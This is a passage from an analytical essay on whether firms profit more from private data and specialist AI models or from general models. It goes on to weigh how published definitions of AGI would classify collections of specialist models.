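Nadella's charge of irony is fair, but it doesn't show which rule would work best. A narrower rule could let customers train in-house models for specified tasks, perhaps for a fee, but forbid them to build a rival general model. OpenAI took a small step toward this in 2023 by making an exception for classifiers.

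Some firms may already benefit from other companies' distillation. The Chinese news site DoNews reports that Anthropic wrote to two American senators in June, saying Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic's models. Anthropic has also accused Zhipu of distilling American models' cyber skills. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Harvey trained Zhipu's GLM-5.2. If distillation improved such models, it also improved the specialised models built on them. In that case, stronger defences against distillation could widen the gap between closed models and the open-weight models that firms can train, which would hurt banks that want to own their models.

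### Banks' bargaining position in December 2026

Banks can refuse to give AI companies their records for training, and AI companies have met some of their demands about data storage. Other firms are also cautious. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes growing "paranoia" about customers' intellectual property.

There is much less evidence that banks can push down prices. The ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 all use Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026), and Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through it. A bank that relies on Claude this heavily can threaten to leave only if it has tested another model on the same work. Nolan reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic form a duopoly that leaves firms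 with too little control over their data and infrastructure. He probably overstates the case, since banks can also choose Google's models or run open-weight ones, but he may be right about tasks that only the best models can do.

PYMNTS concludes that banks are in the stronger bargaining position because they hold years of lending decisions that AI companies want. This is truer of banks as a group than of any one bank. If ten banks have similar lending memos, an AI company needs only one or two of them to agree, and once it has trained on their memos, the others have little left to sell. Each bank may therefore prefer to sell early at a low price. Payment histories are less exposed to this problem because they contain customers' personal data, which a bank can't freely sell, and because each bank has different customers.

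AI companies can also wait or pay for substitute data. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November in the largest initial public offering in history, so it could easily spend $6 million on invented credit memos. A bank can keep its own secrets by refusing to share its archive, but it can't count on that to stop a general model from learning credit analysis.

### The view that workflow is the lasting asset

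*Redesigned workflows are banks' path to a return on AI* (Cao, 2026) argues that models, data and workflows all matter, but that proprietary workflows give a bank its competitive edge. A workflow here is how a bank arranges its work, including who checks what, in which order and with what authority.

Suppose a business loan takes 20 working days to approve. The analyst spends four days writing the memo, and the other 16 are spent waiting for documents, reviews and the credit committee. A model that drafts the memo in an hour only cuts the total to about 16 days. A second bank has the same model and no better data, but it also checks documents as they arrive and lets senior staff approve small loans without the committee, so it decides in five days. A borrower who needs a new machine this month will take the second bank's offer.

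An older theory supports the broader point. *Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) examines why innovators often lose the profits to other firms. Teece argued that when rivals can easily imitate an innovation, the profits tend to go to whoever owns the scarce "complementary assets" needed to sell it, such as specialised factories, distribution or service. For example, the British company EMI developed the first CT scanner but soon lost its lead to competitors such as General Electric, which was better placed to sell and service medical equipment.

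A bank's complementary assets include its licence, its cheap deposits, and its existing customers and their trust. OpenAI can help write a credit memo, but somebody still has to fund the loan, answer to the regulator and absorb the loss if the borrower defaults. If several companies offer equally good models, and hired experts can supply most of what the bank's archive contains, only these assets remain scarce. On this view, a bank should rent the cheapest model, use its data sensibly and put most of its effort into changing how it works.

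Licences and workflows are a good explanation of why AI companies may not take over banks' profits, but a weaker one of why one bank should beat another. Every bank has a licence, so licences protect banks as a group, but banks still compete away the gains from AI among themselves. Workflows differ between banks, but rivals can hire the managers who designed them, and software companies can sell packaged versions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) reports that suppliers of data, workflow software and proprietary content already compete for the same Wall Street budgets. A redesigned approval process might give a bank a lead of a few years, or longer if rivals struggle to change their own habits or old computer systems.

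Forrester supports only part of this view. It agrees that a model's weights lose their value quickly, and it counts distribution as a source of advantage. But it calls data on customers' behaviour, the bank's actions and the outcomes the "true asset". It also thinks only a few institutions have the data, skill and money to train a foundation model from scratch. In its survey, 18% of decision-makers in financial services planned to invest in foundation models over the next 12 months.

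The two views overlap more than their supporters suggest, because a good workflow can produce the data. A bank that records why its committee rejected a loan, and later what happened to the borrower, learns something that a bank with the same customers and a careless process doesn't. Distribution also produces data, because a lender with more borrowers sees more defaults, which lets it price loans better and attract still more borrowers. This advantage stops growing once extra records no longer change the lender's decisions. Only a very large bank would reach that point for ordinary loans, and perhaps no bank would for memos.

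## Where AI revenue goes and how much of it private data explains

If private data already earned firms a great deal, their purchases might show it. In 2026 they are spending far more on general models than on specialised ones, but the published figures measure different things. Anthropic's figure comes from its stock-market filing, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI gave its figure to investors, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Channel Insider's *Mistral Hits $24B Valuation as Europe Backs Sovereign AI* repeats a target that Mistral's finance chief gave Reuters. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in July what customers would spend on each kind of model.

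| | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion | July–September 2026 | Revenue, including cloud partners' cut of sales |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | July–September 2026 | Revenue, without partners' cut of some sales |
| Mistral | $1 billion a year | Target for the end of 2026 | Yearly pace of recurring revenue, all products |
| General models, all sellers | $23.4 billion | Forecast for 2026 | Customers' spending, as Gartner defines it |
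| Specialised models, all sellers | $4.9 billion | Forecast for 2026 | Customers' spending, as Gartner defines it |

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. OpenAI is probably closer behind than the table shows, because the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that if a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. In October, OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year by its own method and about $70 billion by a method closer to Anthropic's. If the same ratio held for the third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would become about $14 billion.

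Neither company is clearly making money yet. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, but would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. OpenAI's adjusted losses widened (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

These accounts also give a rough check on the claim that general models are becoming a cheap commodity. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, the head of the company Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic's revenue then grew 47% in a single quarter. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million, roughly a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. Prices are therefore under some pressure, but growing use has more than made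 up for it. Anthropic's adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 15%, though the company blamed this mainly on expensive short-term computing.

The $17 billion includes revenue from work on private data. When Barclays runs client emails through Claude, for example, it pays Anthropic for a general model's work on the bank's private records. Both Ellison and people who expect general models to win could count those sales as evidence for their forecasts.

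### Mistral and Gartner's specialised models

Mistral's $1 billion is annual recurring revenue, which is usually a recent month's subscription income multiplied by 12. In February the company's revenue was running at a little over $400 million a year, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. In April it forecast $80 million a month by the end of the year, or $960 million a year, SiliconANGLE reports. If monthly revenue rose steadily in between, Mistral would take in about $650 million during 2026. By comparison, Anthropic took in $1 billion every five and a half days in the third quarter.

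Even that $650 million overstates what firms pay Mistral for customisation. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists a coding agent, tools for building other agents, and cloud computing alongside its training platform, Forge. Some customers also choose Mistral because they are nervous about depending on American suppliers, and an unmodified Mistral model would address that concern.

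Gartner's forecast is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Gartner expects specialised models to account for 17% of spending on generative models in 2026, up from 12% in 2025. Spending on specialised models is growing by 210% a year, compared with 104% for general models. If both rates held, spending on specialised models would overtake spending on general ones in 2030, but growth that fast rarely lasts long once a market gets large.

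Anthropic alone had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is well above Gartner's full-year figure for all general models worldwide, so either Gartner counts much less than the companies do, or its forecast was far too low. The 17% share may still be about right, but only if Gartner missed the same proportion of the specialised market as of the general one.

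The other problem is what counts as a specialised model. Gartner (2025) defines these models as ones trained or fine-tuned on data specific to an industry or business process. A medical model trained on published research would qualify, even though anyone could collect the same data. Nubank's nuFormer depends on private data but might add almost nothing to the total, because Nubank built it for its own use.

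A model's share of use can differ from its share of spending. Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general language models. If firms used small models three times as much, and each use cost a tenth as much, they would still spend more than three times as much on general models. A bank might run a small fraud model on every card payment and ask Claude for only a few hundred memos, and it could still spend more on Claude.

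In May, Gartner (2026) forecast $2.59 trillion of spending on AI in 2026. The two kinds of model in the table make up about 1% of that total, while infrastructure such as servers and chips makes up over 45%. On these figures, hardware sellers have the largest sales in AI, whichever side is right about models.

### How many firms train their own

Surveys and usage data give only a rough idea of how many firms train models. The 18% of financial decision-makers who told Forrester that they planned to invest in foundation models may not intend to train any. Pan and colleagues found that most teams had not changed their models' weights, but the study included interviews with only 20 teams. The open models that firms used through Vercel's gateway may have been unmodified.

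The consultancy McKinsey ran a much larger survey in May and June 2026, with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly a quarter of respondents' organisations were using "specialized AI tools" on a large scale, compared with 47% for chatbots. Such a tool might use a model trained on the firm's own records or be ordinary software that thousands of firms buy. I therefore treat a quarter as a generous upper guess for large-scale use of models trained on private data.

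### Gains that don't show up in AI sales

AI sales can greatly understate the value of a specialist model. Nubank's daily scoring of more than 100 million customers, for example, takes about 300 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $220,000 a year, and that is all it would add to AI revenue. If better scores saved Nubank just $1 a year per customer in bad loans, it would save about $100 million a year. The real saving is unknown, and Nubank also has to pay for training and staff, but any benefit would appear in the bank's accounts as lower losses rather than as AI sales.

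General models also create value that their makers don't collect. In the earlier example of the memo tool, most of the benefit went to the bank and its borrowers. Total sales therefore understate the value of both general and specialised models, and there is no reason to think they understate it equally.

Sales can overstate value too. Axios repeats an AI consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If it is true, that accidental spending equals about half of Mistral's yearly revenue target.

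### What firms say about their profits

The firms that use AI are a better place to look. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (roughly operating profit). About 6% attributed 5% or more of those earnings to AI and called its impact significant. Both shares were almost the same as in 2025. McKinsey paid for the survey and advises companies on adopting AI. The answers are respondents' impressions, which nobody checked against the accounts.

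Yet 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. These results are compatible. If an analyst finishes a credit memo a day sooner, the bank earns more only if it makes more good loans, cuts costs or avoids a loss. Just 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had helped shrink the workforce over the past year. Savings within departments were more common. About four in ten respondents at firms using AI in supply chain management reported lower costs there, mostly by 10% or less. According to ITPro, the consultancy Accenture also found a widening gap between basic use of AI and its effect on the whole enterprise, which it blamed on firms changing their processes too slowly.

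General models improved a great deal between the two surveys, but the figure stayed at 37%, which is some evidence against the view that better models raise profits on their own. It is not conclusive, because a firm whose gain rose from 1% of earnings to 4% would have been counted the same way in both years. The figure doesn't support the case for private data either, since McKinsey didn't separate the profits that came from it.

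Of the 6% that McKinsey calls high performers, 44% were using specialised tools on a large scale, compared with 24% of other respondents. The ratio was nearly the same for chatbots, at 77% and 45%. The gap was much wider for redesigning workflows, which almost three-quarters of high performers had done, compared with only a quarter of the others. This fits the view that workflow matters more than the model, but the evidence is weak. There were only 92 high performers, and they also spend more on AI, so it is hard to know which of these habits, if any, caused the profits.

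### Dividing the credit between model and data

Even with perfect accounts, a bank would struggle to say how much of its gain came from private data, because the data and the model are worth more together than separately. Suppose a general model alone would bring the bank $100 million a year, the bank's private data used with older software would bring $10 million, and the model and data together would bring $130 million.

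The bank would lose $30 million of its gain without its data and $120 million without the model. These losses add up to $150 million, which is more than the total gain, because $20 million of the gain needs both and is counted twice. A consultant selling data services could truthfully say that the data is worth $30 million to the bank, though a sceptic could correctly reply that it is worth only $10 million without a good model.

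The Shapley value, a method from game theory, settles this by averaging over the order in which the two arrive:

- If the data comes first, it adds 10 and the model then adds 120.
- If the model comes first, it adds 100 and the data then adds 30.

The average is $20 million for the data and $110 million for the model, so private data gets about 15% of the credit. In effect, the method splits the shared $20 million equally between the two.

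The calculation changes if several general models are equally good, because a second one adds nothing once the bank has the first. With n interchangeable models, the data arrives before all of them in one case out of n + 1, and adds 10. In every other case it adds 30, so its average contribution is 30 − 20/(n + 1).

| Equally good general models | Private data | All general models together | Each general model |
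|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 106.7 | 53.3 |
| 5 | 26.7 | 103.3 | 20.7 |
| 10 | 28.2 | 101.8 | 10.2 |

The credit for private data rises, but never above 30, while each model's credit keeps shrinking. The Shapley value is a way of assigning credit and doesn't predict prices. With ten equally good models, competition would probably push the price close to the cost of running them. Rival banks could then get the same $100 million benefit, and competing for customers might force them to pass most of it to borrowers. The bank would keep the $30 million that its rivals couldn't match.

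In that case general models would create most of the value, and the owners of private data would earn most of the lasting profit. I think much of the disagreement comes from confusing value with profit. Ellison's critics can be right about where the value comes from even if theCUBE Research is right about who profits.

The reverse can also happen. If ten banks held equally useful data and only one company had a good model, the model would get about 118 of the 130 and each bank's data just over 1. Banks with similar credit memos are in roughly this position when an AI company needs to buy from only one of them.

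The figures also depend heavily on the job. For predicting defaults, a general model without the bank's records might be worth only $5 million, while the records might be worth $80 million with old decision trees and $100 million with a modern network trained on them. The Shapley value assigns $87.5 million to the data and $12.5 million to the model. If the bank did both jobs, with one general model for each, data would get $107.5 million of the total $230 million, or 47%. A forecast of private data's share of all AI value therefore depends mostly on how much paid work resembles scoring loans and how much resembles writing memos. These numbers are invented, and I don't know of any firm that has published real ones for all the cases.

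### Measurements that would support each side

A bank could collect such numbers for fraud, where it learns the outcome within weeks. It could randomly divide incoming payments among four systems: its old rules and a general model, each with and without customer histories. For each system, it would add up fraud losses, the cost of wrongly blocked payments and running costs. The differences would show how much the data and the model add, alone and together.

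That still wouldn't show whether the bank should train a model. Testing this would require a fifth system with the same general model and histories, in which the bank trains the model on past outcomes as well as retrieving records. If retrieval raised the gain from 100 to 125 and training raised it to 130, private data would add 30 in total, but only 5 of that would come from training, before subtracting the cost of training. Unlike Ellison's argument, Nadella's requires the additional gain from training to be large.

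The bank would then repeat the test when a new general model came out. Suppose the new model was worth 120 without private data and 140 with it. The bank would be better off, but its data would now add 20 instead of 30. If the amount added kept shrinking with each release, that would be strong evidence that general models will win. If the data kept adding 30 or more, and the trained version kept its lead over retrieval, the evidence would favour specialist models.

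Comparing profits over several years would help show who keeps the money. If banks with their own models kept loan losses lower than similar banks without them, and did so without charging higher interest rates or making fewer loans, that would support the private-data side. High profit margins at Anthropic and OpenAI, even after rivals had matched their models, would support the other side. Anthropic's margins are now easy to follow in its quarterly filings, but a bank's gain from its own model is much harder to see from outside because its published loan losses also rise and fall with the economy.

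## Whether a collection of specialist models would count as AGI

If banks, law firms and hospitals end up doing most of their work with specialist models, those models might together do nearly every job, even though no single one could do everything. Whether the collection would count as AGI depends on the definition. Some published definitions are based on how many tasks a system can do, and others are based on how efficiently it learns new ones. A few allow the system to consist of many separate models.

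Four invented cases bring out the differences:

- The fixed bank has 500 specialists. Each does one job better than the staff do, and none can learn a 501st.
- The training bank has the same 500 specialists, plus an automated service that can train a new one for any office job in a day.
- The slow learner is one general model. It matches skilled adults at ordinary work such as writing and arithmetic, but needs three months of training at each firm before it can do that firm's jobs.
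- The shelved model can do every job that people do at a desk, but its maker never releases it.

### Definitions that count what a system can do

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The plural "systems" allows for a collection of models, and the definition doesn't require learning. The fixed bank fails to meet it only because one bank's jobs are a small part of the economy. If its 500 specialists covered most paid work instead, it could meet the definition without learning anything new.

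*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) raises two problems with this definition. Some tasks that take intelligence, such as artistic work, may have no clear economic value. A system also produces no value until it is used, so a very capable one might fail to qualify for purely legal or social reasons. The shelved model, for example, would outperform people in a test but isn't outperforming anyone at work, and the Charter doesn't specify which matters.

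Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose two scales instead, performance and generality. On the performance scale, a "competent" system does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. On the generality scale, a system is either narrow or general, and a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Competent AGI, the level they think best fits most earlier ideas of AGI, requires competent performance on most cognitive tasks. They place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at virtuoso.

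AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow on these scales. The fixed bank, a collection of such systems, doesn't qualify as AGI, partly because it can't learn. Morris and colleagues consider learning essential because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. The shelved model would count as AGI if it can also learn new skills, since they judge a system only by what it could do.

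*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this scheme for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels instead. Levels seem to better describe the fixed bank of models, which is far from general but can do much more than a single fraud model.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of an educated adult. It uses tests of the human mind to measure ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score. The abilities come from a standard psychological theory of intelligence and include general knowledge, reasoning, visual processing, speed and long-term memory storage.

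Specialised know-how earns no points, so adding a hundred excellent fraud models to the bank of models wouldn't raise its score. The fixed bank can't score above 90%, because nothing in it can store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that can't store new memories would have a form of amnesia, however high its total score. In their 2025 tests, GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for memory storage.

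The training bank probably couldn't pass by training ten more specialists, one for each ability, because the abilities work together. Understanding a film, for example, takes hearing, vision and working memory at once, so ten models that each passed their own test might still fail to follow the plot.

Hendrycks and colleagues also call retrieval and very long inputs "capability contortions", because these techniques make up for a missing memory and hide its absence. But a bank that wants a good credit memo has little reason to care whether the model remembers the borrower's details or looks them up. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a low-rank adapter that keeps changing as the model gains experience. If so, the adapters that firms now use to make specialist models could become part of a general model.

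*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves open whether a model may rely on someone to prompt it. OpenAI's Charter is clearer about this because it specifies highly autonomous systems. Google DeepMind has also moved towards measuring human abilities. Its follow-up to the 2023 levels, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), sets out the parts of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

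### Definitions that measure learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects counting skills as a way to measure intelligence. If an engineer writes a chatbot by typing in an answer to every expected question, the chatbot is only a product of the engineer's intelligence. Chollet thinks the same can be true of a model trained on data, because enough examples can produce high skill at one task without any ability to handle a different one. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release to the public, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

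Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent. He treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, tied to a chosen range of tasks.

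In his terms, the bank's specialists are "skill programs", and we should measure the system that produces them. The fixed bank has no such system. The training bank has one, but we can't tell how intelligent it is from the fact that it finishes "in a day". A service might finish in a day because it runs through a million examples on 10,000 chips. If the slow learner reached the same standard after three months and 2,000 cases, it would be the more intelligent of the two. The shelved model's skills are little evidence of its intelligence either way, since its training data may have covered every job it can do.

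The obvious objection is that a system can be intelligent after it has stopped learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes this point with a formula for the efficiency of learning:

efficiency = ΔC / W

Here ΔC is the useful structure a system gains while it learns, and W is the energy it uses to do so. A finished specialist gains no more structure, so its efficiency is zero. The paper argues that its intelligence isn't zero, because it keeps the structure it built up earlier. On this view, the fixed bank has a good deal of intelligence but can't gain more.

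### Systems of many parts

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, thinks that both sides of this dispute use "intelligence" to mean two things, the ability to learn and the ability to solve hard problems. People call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because the expert can solve hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, the expert would still seem intelligent. Learning and skill normally go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by releasing trained models that don't change afterwards.

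Drexler's alternative to a single general mind is "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a large collection of systems that each perform some task. The collection is general because one of its services is developing new services. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) remarked that the C for "comprehensive" "does the work of the G in AGI".

He pictures tasks as points in a space and each service as a tile that covers some of them. When a request comes in, software could turn it into a list of numbers and find the service with the most similar list, as in document retrieval. If the request falls in a gap between tiles, it goes to a slower service that trains a new model for it. If that fails, it goes to an even slower service that does AI research. None of the existing services has to change, because building a new capability needn't modify the system that builds it.

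The training bank works almost exactly like this. But Drexler sets a high standard for generality. His examples of what the whole collection should be able to do include theoretical physics, spacecraft design and developing the next generation of AI. A service that could train models only for banking would fall well short of that standard.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) put more weight on how the parts cooperate. They describe a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents with different skills, where none of the agents is an AGI by itself. For example, one agent might find company filings for a financial report, a second extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, while an orchestrator assigns the work and combines the results. They would recognise a patchwork AGI by its ability to routinely solve problems that none of its agents could solve alone,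 across a broad enough range of fields.

This matters for the fixed bank, because a system can sometimes do a new job by combining its specialists, without learning a new skill. The bank's 500 specialists can form 124,750 pairs. If the 501st job is to check whether a shop can afford a new lease, a specialist in leases and another in cash flow might be able to do it together. The bank would still fail at any job that needs a skill none of the 500 has. Tomašev and colleagues think that a better orchestrator could turn a network into an AGI quite suddenly, even if no individual agent had improved.

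They expect such networks partly because they think the most advanced general models cost too much for most tasks, so firms will use cheaper specialists and software that chooses among them. Spending in 2026 doesn't support this yet, since Gartner expected customers to spend nearly five times as much on general models as on specialised ones. General models can also be very cheap, as Meta's Muse Ember was on Harvey's legal tasks.

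Not everyone would count a network of specialist models as AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants a single system that can succeed at at least three of five tasks, which include understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. But "single system" is hard to define. Some large models already send each token to a few specialised groups of weights, so users who think they are talking to one model are using a collection of parts. A bank could also put one chat window in front of its 500 specialists, and its customers might not notice that they were using more than one model.

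### The verdicts

| Definition | Fixed bank | Training bank | Slow learner | Shelved model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | No | Yes, once it has trained enough specialists | Yes, after training at enough firms | Unclear |
| Morris and colleagues | No | Yes, if the training service counts | Probably | Yes, if it can learn new skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Not through job skills alone | Depends mainly on its memory | Probably |
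| Chollet (a matter of degree) | Almost none | Depends on how much practice each job takes | Depends on how much practice each job takes | Unknown |
| Drexler | No | Yes, if its range is broad enough | Yes, but slowly | Only if it can develop new abilities |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Probably not | Yes, if the specialists work together | As a single AGI, not a patchwork | As a single AGI, not a patchwork |

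Whether the training bank counts as AGI under the Charter depends on timing. If the economy had 10,000 kinds of office job, all equally valuable, the bank would need 4,501 more specialists to cover most of them. Training one a day would take over 12 years, but with enough chips the bank could train them all at once. The Charter doesn't specify whether a system counts as AGI if it can't yet outperform people but soon could.

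A model that takes months to learn a firm's ways may still count as AGI, since new employees also take months and nobody doubts their general intelligence. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, whether it counts depends on why the training takes so long. The model may pass if it can remember yesterday's conversation and the training is slow because the firm's work is complicated. If it can take in new information only when engineers run a training job, it probably lacks long-term memory.

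### Where the system ends

The fixed bank and the training bank have the same 500 specialists, yet most of the verdicts change between them. If the system includes only the models, both banks are collections of 500 narrow programs. If it also includes the service that makes the models, the training bank can learn almost any office job. Two people could therefore agree on everything the training bank can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because only one of them counts the service as part of the system.

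A surgeon's skill and the ability with which she could have learned law instead are in the same head, so nobody has to decide whether to count both. But a bank's specialist model may run on one machine while the software that trained it runs on another, perhaps under a different owner. If the bank rents its training service from Mistral or Amazon, no deeper fact seems to settle whether the bank's AI is general or only the supplier's. Including the service makes sense for predicting which jobs AI could take over next year, but someone inspecting the model that approves loans today would do better to leave it out.

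It also matters how much of the training people do. Harvey's lawyers wrote the cases and marking criteria that Tenet learned from, and up to three dozen people built Thomson. Revolut comes closest to the training bank, because it can adapt PRAGMA to a new prediction in a few minutes to a few days. But its engineers have to choose what to predict, and all of PRAGMA's jobs are predictions about customers. So at all three companies, the system that learns new jobs includes staff as well as models.

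If the collection includes people, generality is easy to achieve and much less interesting. Morris and colleagues classify Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, as general but not AI. Tomašev and colleagues would still recognise a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs. At Harvey, Thomson Reuters and Revolut, by contrast, people set the goals and the models do narrower work.

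To train a model for an unfamiliar job, a fully automated service would have to find out what the job involves, gather examples, write a test and detect whether the model had learned to cheat on it. Perhaps only a general model could do all that, in which case the service would be using an AGI to train its specialists. Drexler would reply that AI development breaks down into narrower tasks, such as choosing a design or a training method. That is plausible for the technical steps, but less convincing for deciding what good work looks like in a job that nobody has described. Mistral found that its customers most needed help with this decision.

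Some specialists also depend on general models for their training. Tenet and Thomson both began as general models, and general models helped to write or mark their training material. PRAGMA and nuFormer show that a specialist can be trained from scratch, but they process payments rather than contracts. If specialists like Tenet took over office work, the general models they were built from might still include an AGI, so their success would not show that general models were unnecessary.

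### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that researchers should give up AGI as a goal. They say people aren't general either, and only seem so because we judge ourselves by the tasks we evolved to do. Magnus Carlsen is the best chess player in history by human standards, but an ordinary computer program can beat him easily.

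They then ask whether each definition of AGI is achievable, consistent and possible to assess. In their view, OpenAI's definition fails because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks, and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is inconsistent because it treats human abilities as general. They call the 2023 levels unachievable because no system with limited resources could perform well at everything. Their verdicts look a little arbitrary, since their table lists OpenAI's wording twice, once credited to Morris and colleagues, and gives a different reason for its failure each time.

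Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists on the grounds that resources are limited. A system that devotes all its capacity to predicting protein structures should do so better than one that must also learn to fold laundry. Training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can make a model worse at each of them if they require conflicting changes to its weights. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Their practical example is AlphaFold, which succeeded by concentrating on one scientific task.

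They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as the goal, meaning an AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. By that standard, the training bank ranks far above the slow learner, and the shelved model's existing skills don't count.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to the claim that people aren't general. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would cope with every computable environment. He argued that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny part of what is computable. That is true, but office work is also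 a tiny part of what is computable, and an AI that could do all of it would be general enough for most purposes.

The theorem has the same weakness when used as an argument against general models. As Chollet explains, it gives every possible problem equal weight, including countless problems that never come up. Writing a credit memo and reviewing a lease have a lot in common, so practice at one can help with the other. The theorem doesn't show that a general model must do worse than a specialist at either task.

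Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's bitter lesson, but they distinguish building human knowledge about proteins into a model from focusing the model on proteins, and they think this focus will keep improving results. Revolut's and Nubank's models support that view, but OpenAI's specialist programming model doesn't, because a later general model outperformed it.

They also doubt that models that write one token at a time can complete long tasks. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance of getting through n steps without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error per step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is about one in 23,000. But this assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes. Harvey's agents can take more than 1,000 turns on a task, and they still complete some tasks perfectly.

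Speed of adaptation is worth measuring, especially for work that keeps changing. If a job changes every T days and retraining takes L days, an AI is up to date 1 − L/T of the time, or never if L is longer than T. For a job that changes every 30 days, the training bank's models would be current 97% of the time, while the slow learner, which takes 90 days to retrain, would never be current. For a job that changes every two years, the figures are 99.9% and 88%, so the difference matters much less.

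But any single figure for speed depends on which tasks are in the test and how much each one counts. Suppose one system learns fraud detection in a day and tax law in 100 days, while another takes ten days for each. If the two tasks count equally, the first system averages 50.5 days and the second is much faster. If fraud detection makes up 95% of the work, the first averages about six days and is faster. Goldfeder and colleagues say that only useful tasks should count. They don't define "useful" and think their argument doesn't depend on the definition, but their measure changes with which tasks count as useful, so it has much the same problem that they find in OpenAI's definition.

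The goal Goldfeder and colleagues propose is also more general than its name suggests, because they want a system that can learn almost any specialised skill. An AI that can learn to beat people at any human task would be general by Drexler's definition and, if it learned efficiently, by Chollet's. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's and that they mainly object to his calling such a system general.

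Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, described something similar on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He said that a human being isn't an AGI if the term means having every skill from the start, because people know relatively little and rely on continual learning. He imagined releasing an AI like a very bright and eager 15-year-old that would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor, so deployment would include a period of trial and error.

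Sutskever's AI is a faster version of the slow learner. Each copy starts out general and becomes specialised through work, so each firm could end up with a specialist shaped by its own records, much as Nadella hopes. But if the copies could combine what they had learned, one model would soon be able to do all their jobs. Firms would then have specialists only if they kept their copies' experience private. Sutskever did expect companies to specialise, because competition would push them into different niches.

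### "Enterprise AGI" and "Enterprise General Intelligence"

Some companies and analysts use the language of AGI for AI that works inside a single firm. theCUBE Research uses "Enterprise AGI" to mean many agents rather than one model that can do anything. Together, the agents would learn how a particular company works, including the exceptions that nobody wrote down.

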